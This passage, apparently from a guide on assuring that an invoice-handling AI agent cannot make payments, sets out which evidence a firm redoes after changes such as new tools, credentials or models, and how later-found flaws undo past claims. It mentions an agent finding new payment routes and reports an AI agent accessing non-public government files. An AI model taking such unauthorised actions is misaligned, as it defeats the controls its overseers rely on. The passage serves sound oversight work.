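The auditor's conclusion about June does not cover July, so if the firm wants to repeat its claim every month, it has to know which evidence it can reuse. A simple rule is to redo every entry in the evidence table that depends on something that is changing, before the change takes effect. If nobody is sure whether an entry depends on the change, the firm redoes it.

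To apply this rule, the firm has to note next to each entry what it depends on, including version numbers. The tests from 28 May, for example, depend on the agent's token, the bank's approval rule and the connection to the bank. The most likely changes are:

| What changes | What the firm repeats |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool | The list of what the tool can cause, including through other programs; the search through the graph; an attempted payment through the tool |
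| Someone creates a credential or moves one within the agent's reach | The inventory of credentials; the check of its scope at the bank; the direct attempt and the permitted draft, using that credential |
| The firm connects a new service, or an existing one gains a feature | The list of powers that the service has and the agent lacks; the search through the graph |
| The gateway's rules change | The solver's analysis, including a comparison with the old rules; the tests at the limits; the measurement of the new image |
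| The bank's approval rule changes | The test of that rule with a temporary PAY token, from a machine that the agent cannot reach |
| The firm switches to a new model | The test in which the agent tries to pay by any means; the check of which tools the vendor runs for it; any estimate of how often the agent attempts a payment |
| Someone who can release payments leaves or gets a new phone | The bank's list of registered phones; the signed statement about access to them |
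| Someone finds a flaw in a component | Every entry that relied on the component, for as long as the flaw existed; the component's tests after the repair |

Switching to a new model requires little work here because the bank's refusals do not depend on the model. The firm should still repeat the open-ended test, because the new model may find a route that the old one missed.

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. It defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The invoice firm can also plan for changes. If its argument already covers the finance manager adding suppliers to the gateway's list, the firm needs no new evidence when the manager adds one in July.

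Some changes happen without anyone telling the firm. The bank may add a new way to pay, or the accounting system's vendor may switch on a feature. The firm should repeat the main tests and renew its lists every month, even if nothing seems to have changed. If the firm finds a new route, it has to find out when the route opened, and it cannot claim the exclusion from that moment on.

A newly found flaw differs from the other changes because it can undermine a conclusion about the past. A tool that the agent receives in July does not affect a claim about June. But suppose the bank announces in September that its app accepted releases from unregistered phones from 3 to 9 June. The auditor may have approved the claim in July on good evidence, but statement 4 of the argument was false for that week. The claim becomes undecidable unless other evidence shows that the agent had no working login.

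According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, but the agency concerned did not hear about it until 10 September. Because of such delays, the auditor should date the conclusion and list the assumptions it depends on, and the firm should agree in advance to tell everyone who received the conclusion if any assumption turns out to be false.
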